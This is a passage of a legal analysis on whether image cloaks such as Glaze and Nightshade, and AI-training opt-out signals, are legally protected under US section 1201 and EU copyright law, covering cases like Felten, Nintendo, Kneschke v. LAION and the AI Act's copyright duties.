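The center's account is favourable to researchers, and its authors were involved in the proceeding. They acknowledge that the decision isn't an exemption and that researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still be liable. Other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may also apply.

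AI companies that scrape websites could try to use this decision too. If getting around a rate limit isn't circumvention, a scraper that spreads its requests over many accounts or network addresses could argue that it hasn't circumvented anything either. The argument is weaker against SearchGuard, which sets a test as well as slowing bots down. But the decision concerned research on AI systems, and courts don't have to adopt the office's interpretation.

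### Are researchers who publish removal methods at risk?

Researchers can study removal with little risk by using pictures that are out of copyright or asking living artists for permission to use their work. For example, a researcher can put a Glaze cloak on a Van Gogh painting, which is out of copyright, and then remove the cloak. Sharing a removal program is riskier because other people could use it on any picture.

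Section 1201 has permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but neither fits this work well. The encryption exception covers research into flaws in encryption technology, which the statute defines as scrambling and descrambling information with mathematical formulas or algorithms. Researchers must have obtained their copy lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. Courts also consider whether the researchers are trained in the field, tell the copyright owner what they found, and publish in a way that advances knowledge more than it helps infringers.

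Glaze uses an algorithm, but it doesn't scramble a picture in any ordinary sense. An artist who argues that it does, so that cleaning the picture counts as descrambling, would also make it easier for researchers to claim this exception.

The security-testing exception covers accessing a computer, system or network, with its owner's permission, to find or fix a security flaw, so it doesn't extend to pictures. The temporary exemption for good-faith security research doesn't cover pictures either, because it applies only to computer programs.

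Both permanent exceptions allow researchers to make some tools for defeating access controls, but neither exempts them from the separate ban on tools for defeating copy controls. The Macrovision case suggests that this second ban is the more plausible threat to someone who distributes a cloak remover.

### The Felten dispute

The closest precedent involves music watermarks. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to defeat several protections for digital music. Four were watermarks, signals hidden in the sound that compliant devices could detect but listeners weren't supposed to notice. A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported that it had defeated all four. The team gave up its chance at the prize money because accepting it would have meant keeping the methods secret.

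The researchers planned to present a paper at a conference in April 2001. Shortly before the conference, the RIAA, the record companies' trade group, warned Felten by letter that publication could expose the team to action under the DMCA, and the team withdrew the paper. In June the researchers sued for a ruling that they could publish. The RIAA said it did not intend to sue them, and they presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the lawsuit in November because there was no longer a live dispute, so no court decided whether the paper was lawful.

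A watermark, like a cloak, is a hidden change to the work itself that someone can remove without a key. The RIAA dispute shows that a threat can delay research even if the law favors the researchers. But the RIAA represented an industry with money at stake and a record of suing, while the Glaze team are academics who publish in the same field as the people who break their tools. An artist would be more likely to sue than the Glaze team.

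Publishing a paper is also safer than publishing a program. The tool bans cover a "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof", which doesn't naturally describe an explanation in English. In Corley's case, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting DeCSS, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Hönig and colleagues' best method combined existing image-processing techniques, so their paper may help an imitator even without a specialised program.

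LightShed also appeared at USENIX Security, in 2025, but its code is available only to researchers who ask for it. The project page doesn't give a legal reason for this restriction, which makes sense anyway for a tool that could harm artists. Limiting access makes it harder to argue that LightShed's makers are offering the program to the public or marketing it for circumvention. But the ban also covers people who "provide" a tool, with no general exception for research, and US law could apply because one of the three universities involved is in Texas.

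Criminal charges are very unlikely because they require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and nonprofit educational institutions are exempt. A startup that turned the published research into a paid cleaning service would have neither protection.

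## Are these tools protected technological measures in the European Union?

Glaze has a better chance of legal protection in the EU than in the United States, but a court could still reject it. EU law covers measures that restrict unauthorised copying, whether or not they control access. It also bans the act of circumventing them, so an artist could sue the developer who removed Glaze from her picture as well as whoever supplied the removal program. No EU court appears to have ruled on a protective perturbation such as Glaze. To win, an artist would have to show that Glaze restricts something copyright reserves to her, and that it works well enough to count as "effective".

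### What Article 6 covers

The European Parliament and Council (2001) addressed the InfoSoc Directive to the EU's member states, so an artist sues under the national law that implements it. In Germany, for example, that law is section 95a of the Copyright Act. The directive requires sanctions to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but, unlike US law, sets no fixed sum per violation.

Under Article 6(3), a technological measure is any technology, device or component that, in its normal operation, is "designed to prevent or restrict acts" the rightholder hasn't authorised. To be protected, the measure must also be "effective". It is effective if it "achieves the protection objective" and the rightholder uses it to control the use of a work through an access control, a copy control or a "protection process, such as encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work".

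Compared with section 1201, the main differences are these:

| | US, section 1201 | EU, Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the measure do? | Control access, or limit an act reserved to the copyright owner | Prevent or restrict acts the rightholder hasn't authorised |
| Is defeating it unlawful? | Only if it is an access control | Yes, if it is effective |
| Does the person have to know? | No | Yes, or have reasonable grounds to know |
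| Can a company make a removal tool purely for its own use? | Unclear | Probably not. The ban covers "possession for commercial purposes" |
| Does it matter how easily people can defeat the measure? | Very little | To some extent |

Glaze fits the EU wording fairly well. It transforms the work by altering its pixels, and training a model on a picture is a "use" of it in the ordinary sense. Glaze has no key or authorised process, but Article 6 doesn't require either.

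The phrase "such as" in the definition introduces examples, and the EU's highest court has told national judges to read the definition broadly. Both points weaken an argument a developer could make, that "other transformation" must mean something similar to encryption and scrambling, which make a work unusable until someone reverses them. On that narrower reading, Glaze might not qualify, because a Glazed picture is still usable for almost everything except training.

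### Restricting one use of a public picture

The same court has accepted that a rightholder can show a work to everyone and still use technology to restrict one use of it. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, a German online library, displays thumbnails of artworks. VG Bild-Kunst, which licenses visual artists' work, would license the thumbnails only if the library's operator took technical steps against framing, in which another website displays a picture inside its own page. The operator considered that condition unreasonable and sued.

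In *VG Bild-Kunst v SPK* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the artists' society. It held that if a rightholder has adopted or required measures against framing, another website that gets around them is communicating the work to a new public and needs permission. This was so even though anyone could see the thumbnails for free on the library's own site. The court reasoned that artists shouldn't have to choose between tolerating unauthorised use and not publishing. AI scraping presents illustrators with much the same choice.

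The judgment is less helpful to an artist on how she can express her wishes. It holds that she can limit her consent to this kind of sharing only through effective technological measures within the meaning of Article 6, because internet users might otherwise find it hard to tell whether she objects. Glaze doesn't show a developer that the artist objects. Moreover, the case concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, and the court didn't decide whether any particular anti-framing technique satisfied Article 6.

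### Does copyright have to reserve the restricted act?

Read literally, Article 6 could protect a measure that blocks any use the rightholder hasn't approved, including uses that don't need approval under copyright law. The legal scholar Séverine Dusollier describes how critics blamed this wording for creating "paracopyright", control that isn't bound by the limits of copyright. *Game Over for Excessive TPM?*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains that it remained unclear whether software companies could use technical means to restrict uses that need no permission.

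The question reached the Court of Justice in Nintendo v. PC Box. Nintendo's DS and Wii consoles checked each game for an encrypted code and would not run games without one. The check blocked pirated copies, but also independent programs, including ones for playing music and films. PC Box, an Italian seller, offered equipment that switched the check off. It argued that Nintendo's real aim was to block the independent software. A court in Milan asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

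The Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) held that the definition of a technological measure was broad enough to cover one split between a console and a game. But it also held that the unauthorised acts in Article 6 are those listed in Articles 2 to 4 of the directive, namely reproducing a work, communicating it to the public and distributing it. A measure is legally protected only so far as it guards against acts that need the rightholder's permission.

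That largely answers the critics, and it brings the EU test closer to the American definition of a copy control than the wording suggests. It is also the biggest obstacle to legal protection for Glaze. Nobody needs an artist's permission to imitate her style, so a measure that prevents only imitation isn't protected.

Her best answer is that nobody can train a model on her pictures without copying them. The reproduction right in Article 2 covers temporary and permanent copies, "by any means and in any form", so it includes the downloaded file and probably the copies software makes during training. Unauthorised training therefore involves unauthorised reproduction, and she used Glaze to stop it.

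The developer can reply that Glaze doesn't stop any of those copies. The artist would point out that Article 6 covers measures that "restrict" copying as well as those that "prevent" it, and that under the Nintendo judgment, a measure's objective matters. Copying is arguably restricted if the copy is useless for its intended purpose.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the developer's seems somewhat stronger against Glaze, because Glaze's makers present it mainly as a defence against style mimicry. The developer's argument is weaker against Nightshade, whose makers describe it as a way to push companies into licensing the works they train on, since a licence is permission to copy.

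### What if an exception already allows the copying?

EU law has two exceptions for text and data mining. One covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightholders can't opt out of it. The other covers anyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has reserved their rights. If either exception applies to a developer's copies, the developer can argue that there was no unauthorised act for the cloak to restrict.

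Article 6(4), however, suggests that a measure stays protected even when an exception applies. If a measure blocks someone who is entitled to use an exception, and rightholders don't solve the problem voluntarily, member states must make sure that rightholders give that person "the means of benefiting" from the exception, provided the person has legal access to the work. This procedure would be unnecessary if a measure lost its protection whenever an exception applied. It also implies that the person has to ask for those means rather than break the measure.

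Article 6(4) originally covered only a list of older exceptions. Article 7(2) of the 2019 Copyright Directive extends most of Article 6(4) to the mining exceptions, but not the paragraph that excludes works people access online, at a time of their choosing, on agreed contractual terms. A university that subscribes to an online picture library can therefore use the procedure too.

The procedure works oddly with Glaze because there is no key to hand over, so "the means of benefiting" would presumably be the original file. A university research group could ask the illustrator for copies of her pictures without Glaze, and she might have to provide them. In principle, a company relying on the general exception could ask too, but she can prevent that by reserving her rights.

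Reserving her rights with an opt-out tag also strengthens her circumvention claim in the EU. Once she has validly opted out, the general exception no longer covers the company. It then needs her permission to copy, and copying without it is an unauthorised act for the cloak to restrict. In the United States, the tag does not help a claim about the cloak.

Without an opt-out, the developer's argument is stronger than Article 6(4) suggests. DVD encryption obstructs much illegal copying, so it makes sense to protect it even against the occasional person whose copying falls under an exception. A cloak obstructs only training, so if every company may lawfully copy an openly posted picture for training, the cloak restricts hardly any illegal copying, and it is hard to see what the law would be protecting under Nintendo.

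### How well does the measure have to work?

Under the Nintendo judgment, a measure can be effective without achieving its objective every time. Otherwise, anyone who defeated a measure could argue that it wasn't effective, and Article 6 would protect nothing. The court went into more detail in July 2026, in a dispute about Anne Frank's manuscripts.

Parts of those manuscripts are under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037 but free for anyone to use in Belgium and many other countries. In 2021 the Anne Frank Foundation and its partners published a scholarly edition online. They used geo-blocking, which checks the location of a visitor's internet address, to keep out readers in countries where copyright still applied. The Anne Frank Fund, which owns the copyright, objected that Dutch readers could get in with a VPN, which makes a visitor appear to be somewhere else.

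The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that geo-blocking can be effective if it is "state of the art", even though people can get around it. A national court should consider whether the measure suits its purpose, how technology has developed, what ways around the measure exist, and whether another measure would give similar protection with less interference in lawful activities. A measure can be ineffective because people can defeat it, but other factors may outweigh that. The court was deciding whether the Foundation had communicated the work to Dutch readers, not ruling on circumvention, but it was interpreting the word "effective" in Article 6(3).

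The website also asked visitors to declare which country they were in. The court held that this wasn't an effective measure, because it relied only on visitors answering honestly. By the same reasoning, opt-out signals don't seem to qualify as effective technological measures, because they work only if the scraper's operator chooses to obey them, as Judge Stein found with robots.txt. Their role in EU law is instead to reserve rights. A log-in page doesn't depend on honesty, and the judgment mentions password-protected access as one of the stronger alternatives to geo-blocking.

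A cloak doesn't depend on the developer's honesty either, so the question is how well it works. Removal studies matter more here than in the United States because the EU test considers the ways around a measure, but studies of deliberate removal may weaken an artist's case less than expected. A VPN is cheap, easy to use and defeats geo-blocking almost completely, yet that wasn't enough to make geo-blocking ineffective under that test. A developer who argues that a cloak is ineffective because LightShed or a general-purpose image model can remove it is making a similar argument.

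The more damaging evidence is that Glaze can lose effectiveness even when no one is trying to remove it. Geo-blocking stops ordinary visitors who take no special steps, but Hönig and colleagues found that Glaze worked noticeably less well when they used a slightly different training script. A court might doubt that a measure suits its purpose if such an ordinary choice weakens it.

It is also unclear which date a court would use to judge "state of the art". An artist who posted a picture in 2023 may have used the best version of Glaze then available, but that version may be well out of date when someone cleans the picture in 2026. If the court used the later date, artists would have to keep replacing their old uploads.

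The two tools differ on the part of the test about lawful activities. Glaze mostly affects people who train a model on one artist's work, and the public can still see the pictures. A log-in page would protect an illustrator's work better but would also keep out potential clients. In the Anne Frank case, the court accepted a weaker measure partly because passwords would have cut off free access for readers entitled to it. The illustrator can make a similar argument for Glaze, although nobody has a legal right to see her portfolio.

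Nightshade interferes much more than Glaze. If it works, it damages a model for everyone who uses it, regardless of whose pictures the model mostly learned from. It could also spoil a dataset that a university is entitled to build under the research exception. Nightshade may therefore fail on proportionality even if it has the better purpose, while Glaze is easier to defend as proportionate but may fail because of its purpose.

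### The German case on youtube-dl

A German appeal court has taken a practical approach to effectiveness in a case about YouTube's rolling cipher. Sony, Universal and Warner sued Uberspace, which hosted the website of youtube-dl, an open-source download program. Uberspace didn't host the program, which the website linked to on GitHub.

*Music Industry v. Uberspace*, by GFF, a German civil liberties group that supported the defence, argues that YouTube had no technical protection to circumvent, because it openly sends out all the information needed to download a video, with no encryption or secret key. Anyone can save the file through an ordinary browser. Uberspace described how to do this in Firefox by opening the developer settings, filtering the data for audio, then copying and shortening an address.

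The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected this in November 2024. According to heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*, the judges thought these steps were too complicated for the average user, so the cipher was an effective measure. Other programs could also download the videos, but that made no difference. In *Lexmark*, an open route defeated the claim, whereas the Hamburg court discounted the route because most people wouldn't find it.

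This test would help an artist if the court considered the average visitor to her website, who doesn't know how to remove a cloak. But that visitor doesn't train image generators. If the court considered the average person who does, the artist would have to answer Hönig and colleagues' conclusion that even low-skilled forgers could defeat these tools with existing methods.

The labels had already won in the Hamburg Regional Court on 31 March 2023, and GFF (2023) published an appeal brief challenging that ruling. The youtube-dl website went offline in August 2023, according to TorrentFreak's *Youtube-dl Site Goes Offline as Hosting Provider Enforces Court-Ordered Ban*. heise online's *OLG Hamburg* reports that the appeal court upheld an order barring Uberspace's owner from helping others circumvent the protection on recordings by three named artists, and confirmed that he owes damages in principle.

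IFPI (2024), the record industry's international trade body, called the decision final and said the court had not authorised a further appeal. The owner was still considering his options at that point, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’*, and the program was still on GitHub. The decision doesn't bind courts in other EU countries, so one of them could side with GFF on the same facts.

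### Removal tools and what the developer knew

Uberspace also argued that journalists and activists use youtube-dl to archive newsworthy videos before someone has them deleted. The Hamburg court considered this irrelevant if people in practice mainly used the program to circumvent protections. This focus on actual use fits *Nintendo* (2014), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested comparing how often people use a device to infringe copyright with how often they use it for other purposes.

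A dedicated cloak remover would probably fail this comparison if cloaks count as effective measures. Ordinary resizing software and general-purpose image models should pass easily. According to the directive's introduction, the rules also shouldn't prohibit "devices or activities" with another commercially significant purpose. The Uberspace case suggests that a company could be liable in Germany for hosting a page that only links to a remover.

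The introduction says that these rules shouldn't hinder research into cryptography, but it doesn't mention other security research. That is awkward for the LightShed team, one of whose universities is in Darmstadt, Germany, because Glaze isn't a form of cryptography.

For the person who strips the protection, knowledge matters most, because Article 6(1) applies only to someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that they are pursuing circumvention. This requirement deals with accidental removal much more neatly than section 1201 does. A developer who has never heard of Glaze and runs img2dataset with its default settings isn't pursuing circumvention, while one who runs LightShed obviously is.

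Many real cases would fall between these. Suppose a company passes its whole collection through an image model and says it is doing so to improve picture quality. If its engineers' messages show that they chose the model because it also removes cloaks, those messages would be strong evidence against the company. A letter from an artist stating that her pictures are Glazed could also give the company reasonable grounds to know. The Hamburg judges were fairly strict about this with youtube-dl users, holding that anyone who follows instructions in several steps to download a song through such a service must realise that they are getting around a protection.

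Training a model to tolerate cloaks should be legally safer than removing them. According to the directive's introduction, nobody has to design products to respond to technological measures. US law has a similar "no mandate" rule. In both the EU and the United States, the law is less certain if a developer deliberately trains its model to resist Glaze.

### Deleting a notice

Article 7 of the InfoSoc Directive is the EU's counterpart to section 1202. It prohibits knowingly removing or altering "electronic rights-management information" without authority, and distributing copies from which someone has removed it. As under section 1202, the person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will help or hide an infringement.

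The definition covers information that identifies a work or its rightholder, as well as "information about the terms and conditions of use" and codes that represent it. The Data Mining field in an image file fits well, particularly because its value can be a code. The information must come from the rightholder, so a tag that a website adds to every picture on its own initiative might not qualify. It must also be associated with a copy of the work or appear in connection with the work's communication to the public. A "noai" notice in a web page or HTTP header could meet this condition, but a scraper that simply doesn't save the notice may not have removed it from anything.

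An artist may find it easier to prove the link to infringement in the EU than in the United States, where a finding of fair use can end the claim. Suppose a dataset builder deletes the Data Mining field from her picture and passes the file on, and the next company sees no objection and trains on it. If her opt-out was valid, the general mining exception doesn't cover that copying, and the builder made the copying more likely by removing the notice. A builder who knew what the field was for would struggle to deny having reason to expect this result. A builder who didn't notice that its software dropped the field has a good defence, as CoreLogic did, because Article 7 applies only to people who act knowingly.

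### The United Kingdom

The UK implemented Articles 6 and 7 in sections 296ZA to 296ZG of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and kept those sections when it left the EU. The official UK copy of Article 6, *Obligations as to technological measures*, hasn't been amended since the end of 2020, and the government publishes it only to help people interpret UK legislation. The 1988 Act is clearer than the directive on the hardest point, because it protects a measure only against acts that copyright restricts. An artist in Britain would therefore face the same objection as under Nintendo, but the objection would come from the text of the statute. The judgments on framing and on Anne Frank's manuscripts came after the UK left, so British courts may consider them but don't have to follow them.

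## When does an opt-out make AI training unlawful in the European Union?

An opt-out makes AI training unlawful in the EU if the artist has validly reserved her rights and the developer still copies her work there without a licence or another exception that allows it. She doesn't have to show that anyone circumvented a technical protection, because a valid opt-out removes the exception that would have allowed the copying. Most of the argument is therefore about which opt-outs are valid, and courts have disagreed on this.

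### The two mining exceptions

Copying a picture to train AI on it normally requires the artist's permission. The 2019 Copyright Directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns or correlations. EU courts have so far consistently treated AI training as a form of TDM, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*.

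| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose? | Scientific research | Any |
| Do they need lawful access to the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| How long can they keep the copies? | As long as research needs them, including for checking results | As long as the mining needs them |

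A developer meets the lawful-access condition for a picture that anyone can open on the web. If it breaks through a paywall, it fails that condition and can lose the exception even if the publisher never opted out.

The Article 3 exception is mainly for universities, museums and libraries. A body doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Contract terms can't override the exception, but Article 3(3) lets rightholders protect the security and integrity of the networks and databases that hold their works, as long as they do no more than necessary. For example, an online picture library could slow down a university's scraper that was overloading its servers. The library would struggle to defend a Glaze cloak on this ground, because a cloak doesn't protect a server.

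A company that trains on pictures collected by university researchers can't rely on the university's exception under Article 3, because it makes its own copies and needs Article 4 or a licence for them. It is also unclear whether the researchers may publish the pictures. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open licences of that name, asks the European Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) to clarify Article 3 so that researchers can share their mining datasets publicly and others can reproduce the work.

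### One opt-out under two laws

Suppose the illustrator's picture carries a Data Mining field that forbids AI training, and that the field is a valid opt-out. A company in Dublin and another in California both ignore the field and train on the picture.

The Dublin company has infringed her copyright unless another exception applies, whether or not the field is a technological measure. In California, ignoring the field isn't circumvention under the rulings so far, and the result depends on fair use.

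Her claim in Dublin may not be worth much money, though. She can ask for an order to stop the copying, and for damages if the company knew or should have known that it was infringing, but a court might set the damages at roughly the price of a licence.

She also has to show that the copying took place where EU copyright law applies. If the Dublin company scraped and trained entirely on servers in Virginia, her case would be much harder.

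An artist may win without opting out. In GEMA v. OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the text and data mining exception didn't cover the copies inside them. This was a first-instance ruling. It concerned lyrics that users could retrieve almost word for word, so it would help an illustrator only if a model could reproduce her actual pictures.

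### Kneschke v. LAION

The most detailed ruling on opt-outs concerns the LAION-5B dataset. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sold pictures through a stock photo agency whose website terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content. In the second half of 2021, LAION, the nonprofit that built the dataset, downloaded one of his pictures from the site to check whether its caption matched the image. Kneschke sued LAION for making that copy.

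The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested that LAION couldn't have relied on the general exception, because the agency's notice was in ordinary text, which language models can process, and so might count as machine-readable.

In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result but disagreed about the notice. It held that both exceptions covered LAION's copying. For content posted online, Germany's version of Article 4(3) requires a machine-readable reservation. The court held that software must be able to interpret the reservation well enough to leave the work out automatically, not just load the text. Wolters Kluwer describes this requirement as machine-readable and "actionable".

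The agency's notice failed partly because it didn't mention text and data mining, and working out from its general wording whether it covered mining "requires machine text comprehension". The court also judged the notice by the technology available when LAION made the copy in 2021, and language models that could reliably do this weren't widely available then.

The timing rule is sensible, since a developer can't obey a notice that its software can't understand. But it means the ruling mostly protects old datasets. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying in 2025. The doubt is stronger for 2026, because it would be odd for an AI company to argue that no machine could understand a sentence forbidding AI training.

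It could still argue about reliability. LAION told the appeal court that software must locate, understand and correctly classify a restriction without risk of error, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. That standard is demanding, and people don't meet it with legal terms either. But understanding one notice is different from finding the right notice for each of five billion pictures, many of which appear on several websites with different terms.

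LAION fed the copy into an existing model to check a caption and didn't train a model on it, so the case is also not quite about training. The appeal court's test may not be final, because the court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

### What other courts have accepted

The Amsterdam District Court had taken a similar approach in late 2024 in DPG Media v. HowardsHome. HowardsHome, a Dutch news-monitoring business, scraped publishers' websites to tell its customers about new articles. The publishers said they had opted out, but their robots.txt files excluded only certain named AI crawlers, not HowardsHome's. The court held that Article 4(3) doesn't require any particular technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The publishers' files didn't reserve their rights against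 HowardsHome.

An illustrator who blocks only GPTBot could have the same problem with every other company.

In October 2025, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court was much more generous to rightholders. It held that a ban on scraping or data mining in a website's public privacy or data policy could be an appropriate reservation of rights. Wolters Kluwer notes that the court in effect treated anything publicly available online as machine-readable. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training.

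The Hamburg test seems closer to the purpose of Article 4(3), because the exception is for automated processing, which would be impractical if a lawyer had to interpret each opt-out. The Danish view also has some support, because the directive's introduction lists a website's terms and conditions, alongside metadata, as an example of machine-readable means. Only the Court of Justice can settle the disagreement for the whole EU.

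### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice has a case that could settle this question, but it may not settle it. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, sued Google after the Gemini chatbot summarised one of its articles, about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the company relies on a separate EU right for press publishers and doesn't claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court referred four questions in April 2025, two of them about training, and the Court of Justice heard the case in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

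Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) had argued a year earlier that the Budapest court misdescribed the technology and so turned the dispute into one about training.

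He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In his view the general mining exception does, as a rule, cover the training of large language models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits he placed on it:

- **Lawful access.** A developer can't collect from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites, and it can't circumvent technical protection measures.
- **Opt-outs.** Robots.txt is a common way to reserve rights, and so is Google-Extended, the name Google lets sites use in robots.txt to refuse AI uses. A reservation in a site's terms can also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it.

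The point about terms fits the Hamburg ruling well, because both make the answer depend on what software can do at the time. It would be harder to reconcile with the Danish approach.

The first limit, lawful access, connects the mining exception to the law on circumvention. If a scraper disguises itself to get past a bot check, and the check is an effective technological measure, the artist could have two claims, one for the circumvention and one for the copying that the exception no longer covers. The argument is harder to make about a cloak such as Glaze, because someone who downloads a Glazed picture from a public page already has lawful access, and removing the cloak later doesn't obviously change that.

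*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) isn't binding, and Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow his advice, they won't rule on training. That would disappoint the Commission, which had told the European Parliament that this case would settle how to interpret Article 4. It might suit Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, whose *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) urged the court to be cautious. The judges are deliberating and haven't set a date for judgment.

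Until they rule, the position on the main signals is probably this:

| Signal | Is it a valid opt-out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for all crawlers | Probably | Also turns away search engines |
| robots.txt rule for one named crawler | Probably, against that crawler only | The artist has to know every crawler's name |
| Notice in a website's terms | Increasingly likely for recent copying, unlikely for 2021 | Software has to find and interpret it |
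| Data Mining field in the image file | Probably, since it uses fixed values | Disappears if someone re-saves the file without it |
| Glaze or Nightshade alone | Probably not | Doesn't state anything |

### Could a cloak be an opt-out?

The Glaze team's suggestion that a cloak counts as an opt-out matters more legally in the EU than in the United States, because EU law gives an opt-out a defined effect. An artist could argue that a cloak is literally machine-readable. LightShed recognised almost every Nightshade image in tests, so a developer could run a detector over its collection and skip every image it flagged. This would exclude the work through an automated process, as the Hamburg court requires.

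Article 4(3) requires the rightholder to reserve the use "expressly", which is hard to do with Glaze. A developer can use a detector to learn that somebody ran a picture through Glaze, but must then infer that this person held the rights and objected to all training, when she may only have wanted to stop people imitating her style. The Hamburg court rejected a written notice that bots couldn't download anything, because its meaning needed interpretation. A pattern of pixels has no agreed meaning, so it needs much more interpretation than that notice did.

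The timing rule also weakens the case for treating a cloak as an opt-out. LightShed didn't exist when artists began using Glaze in 2023, and its code is available only for research. An ordinary developer couldn't have been expected to detect cloaks then, and perhaps still can't be.

A cloak could still be useful evidence. A company that detects a cloak and removes it can hardly claim it had no idea the artist might object. A court might then ask why the company didn't look for her robots.txt file or metadata tag. But she still needs one of those to opt out.

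### When the signal disappears before the next developer arrives

If a dataset builder passes on the illustrator's picture without her Data Mining field, the next company will find no objection in the file. The directive doesn't specify whether that company may train on the picture.

The artist would point out that under Article 4(3), the test is whether the rightholder has reserved the use of her work, and the provision does not mention whether the developer saw the reservation. She reserved it in the file she posted. If someone else could cancel the reservation by deleting a field, opt-outs would last only until the first careless re-save, and companies would have a reason to buy data from careless suppliers.

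The company would reply that a reservation has to be "appropriate", and that courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam read this as a practical test. It would add that no automated process could have found an opt-out in the file the company received, and that Article 4 was meant to give developers some certainty about what they could copy.

The artist's argument seems to fit the wording better, particularly where her original page still carries the signal and the dataset lists the page's address, because the company could have checked. If the only surviving copy is an anonymous file in a folder, a court may be more sympathetic to the company. Even then, the company's ignorance of the opt-out might be more relevant to damages, which usually depend on what an infringer knew or should have known, than to whether the exception applies. The builder that knowingly deleted the field separately risks liability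 under Article 7 of the InfoSoc Directive.

Because LAION-5B contains the addresses of pictures instead of the pictures themselves, each developer has to visit the original websites and can check again for opt-outs. An artist who opted out after LAION built its list can therefore still reserve her rights against developers who download her pictures after that. Her opt-out wouldn't make LAION's earlier copying unlawful, since the exception applied when LAION made its copy.

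Location-based signals have a different weakness. Robots.txt covers only the site that hosts it, so it doesn't help if a client posts the same picture on another site with no restrictions. The artist could argue that she reserved her rights in the work, not just in one copy, but a developer that visited only the client's site would again say that its software had no opt-out to detect.

A study for the European Commission proposes a registry that would deal with both problems. According to Out-Law News' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, it would use digital fingerprints computed from the content. A fingerprint stays the same, or nearly so, when someone renames a file, converts it to another format or makes a near-identical copy. A developer could compute each picture's fingerprint and look it up, even if the metadata was missing. Presumably a Glazed picture and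 its cleaned version would also match, since they look almost the same, but that would need testing. The registry wouldn't decide who owns a work, so it would need a way to handle people who register pictures that aren't theirs.

### What the AI Act adds

An artist who relies on copyright has to find out that a company used her work and then sue. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the company directly. Under Article 53(1)(c), anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technologies. This duty also covers openly released models. According to the Act's introduction, it should apply wherever the training took place. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding opt-outs by training abroad.

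The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty, which doesn't turn foreign copying into infringement in the EU or give the illustrator a claim for damages. The duty also doesn't cover the person Glaze was designed to stop, a hobbyist who fine-tunes an existing model on 20 of her pictures. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model generally become its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hobbyist uses far less, although copyright law still applies to the copying.

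Companies can show compliance by following the copyright chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Two commitments in the copyright chapter directly concern anti-training protections.

In Measure 1.2 of the code, signatories promise not to circumvent effective technological measures when they crawl the web. The main examples are paywalls and subscription barriers, and the definition comes from Article 6(3) of the InfoSoc Directive. If a court decided that Glaze met that definition, the promise could in principle cover Glaze too. But the measure is about crawling, so a company that downloads a Glazed picture in the ordinary way and removes the Glaze later can argue that its crawler didn't circumvent anything.

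Measure 1.3 commits signatories to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other suitable machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted or an EU-level process has agreed on. Ziff Davis accuses OpenAI of reconfiguring a crawler to disregard robots.txt. OpenAI signed the code, so such conduct would break its European commitments, even though a New York judge held that it isn't circumvention under US law.

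This measure also covers only crawling by the company or on its behalf. A company that takes a finished dataset from somebody else would have to work out from the general duty in Article 53, which has no such limit, how carefully to check for lost signals.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand information, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone over opt-outs yet. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) says the office supervises companies whether or not they signed the code.

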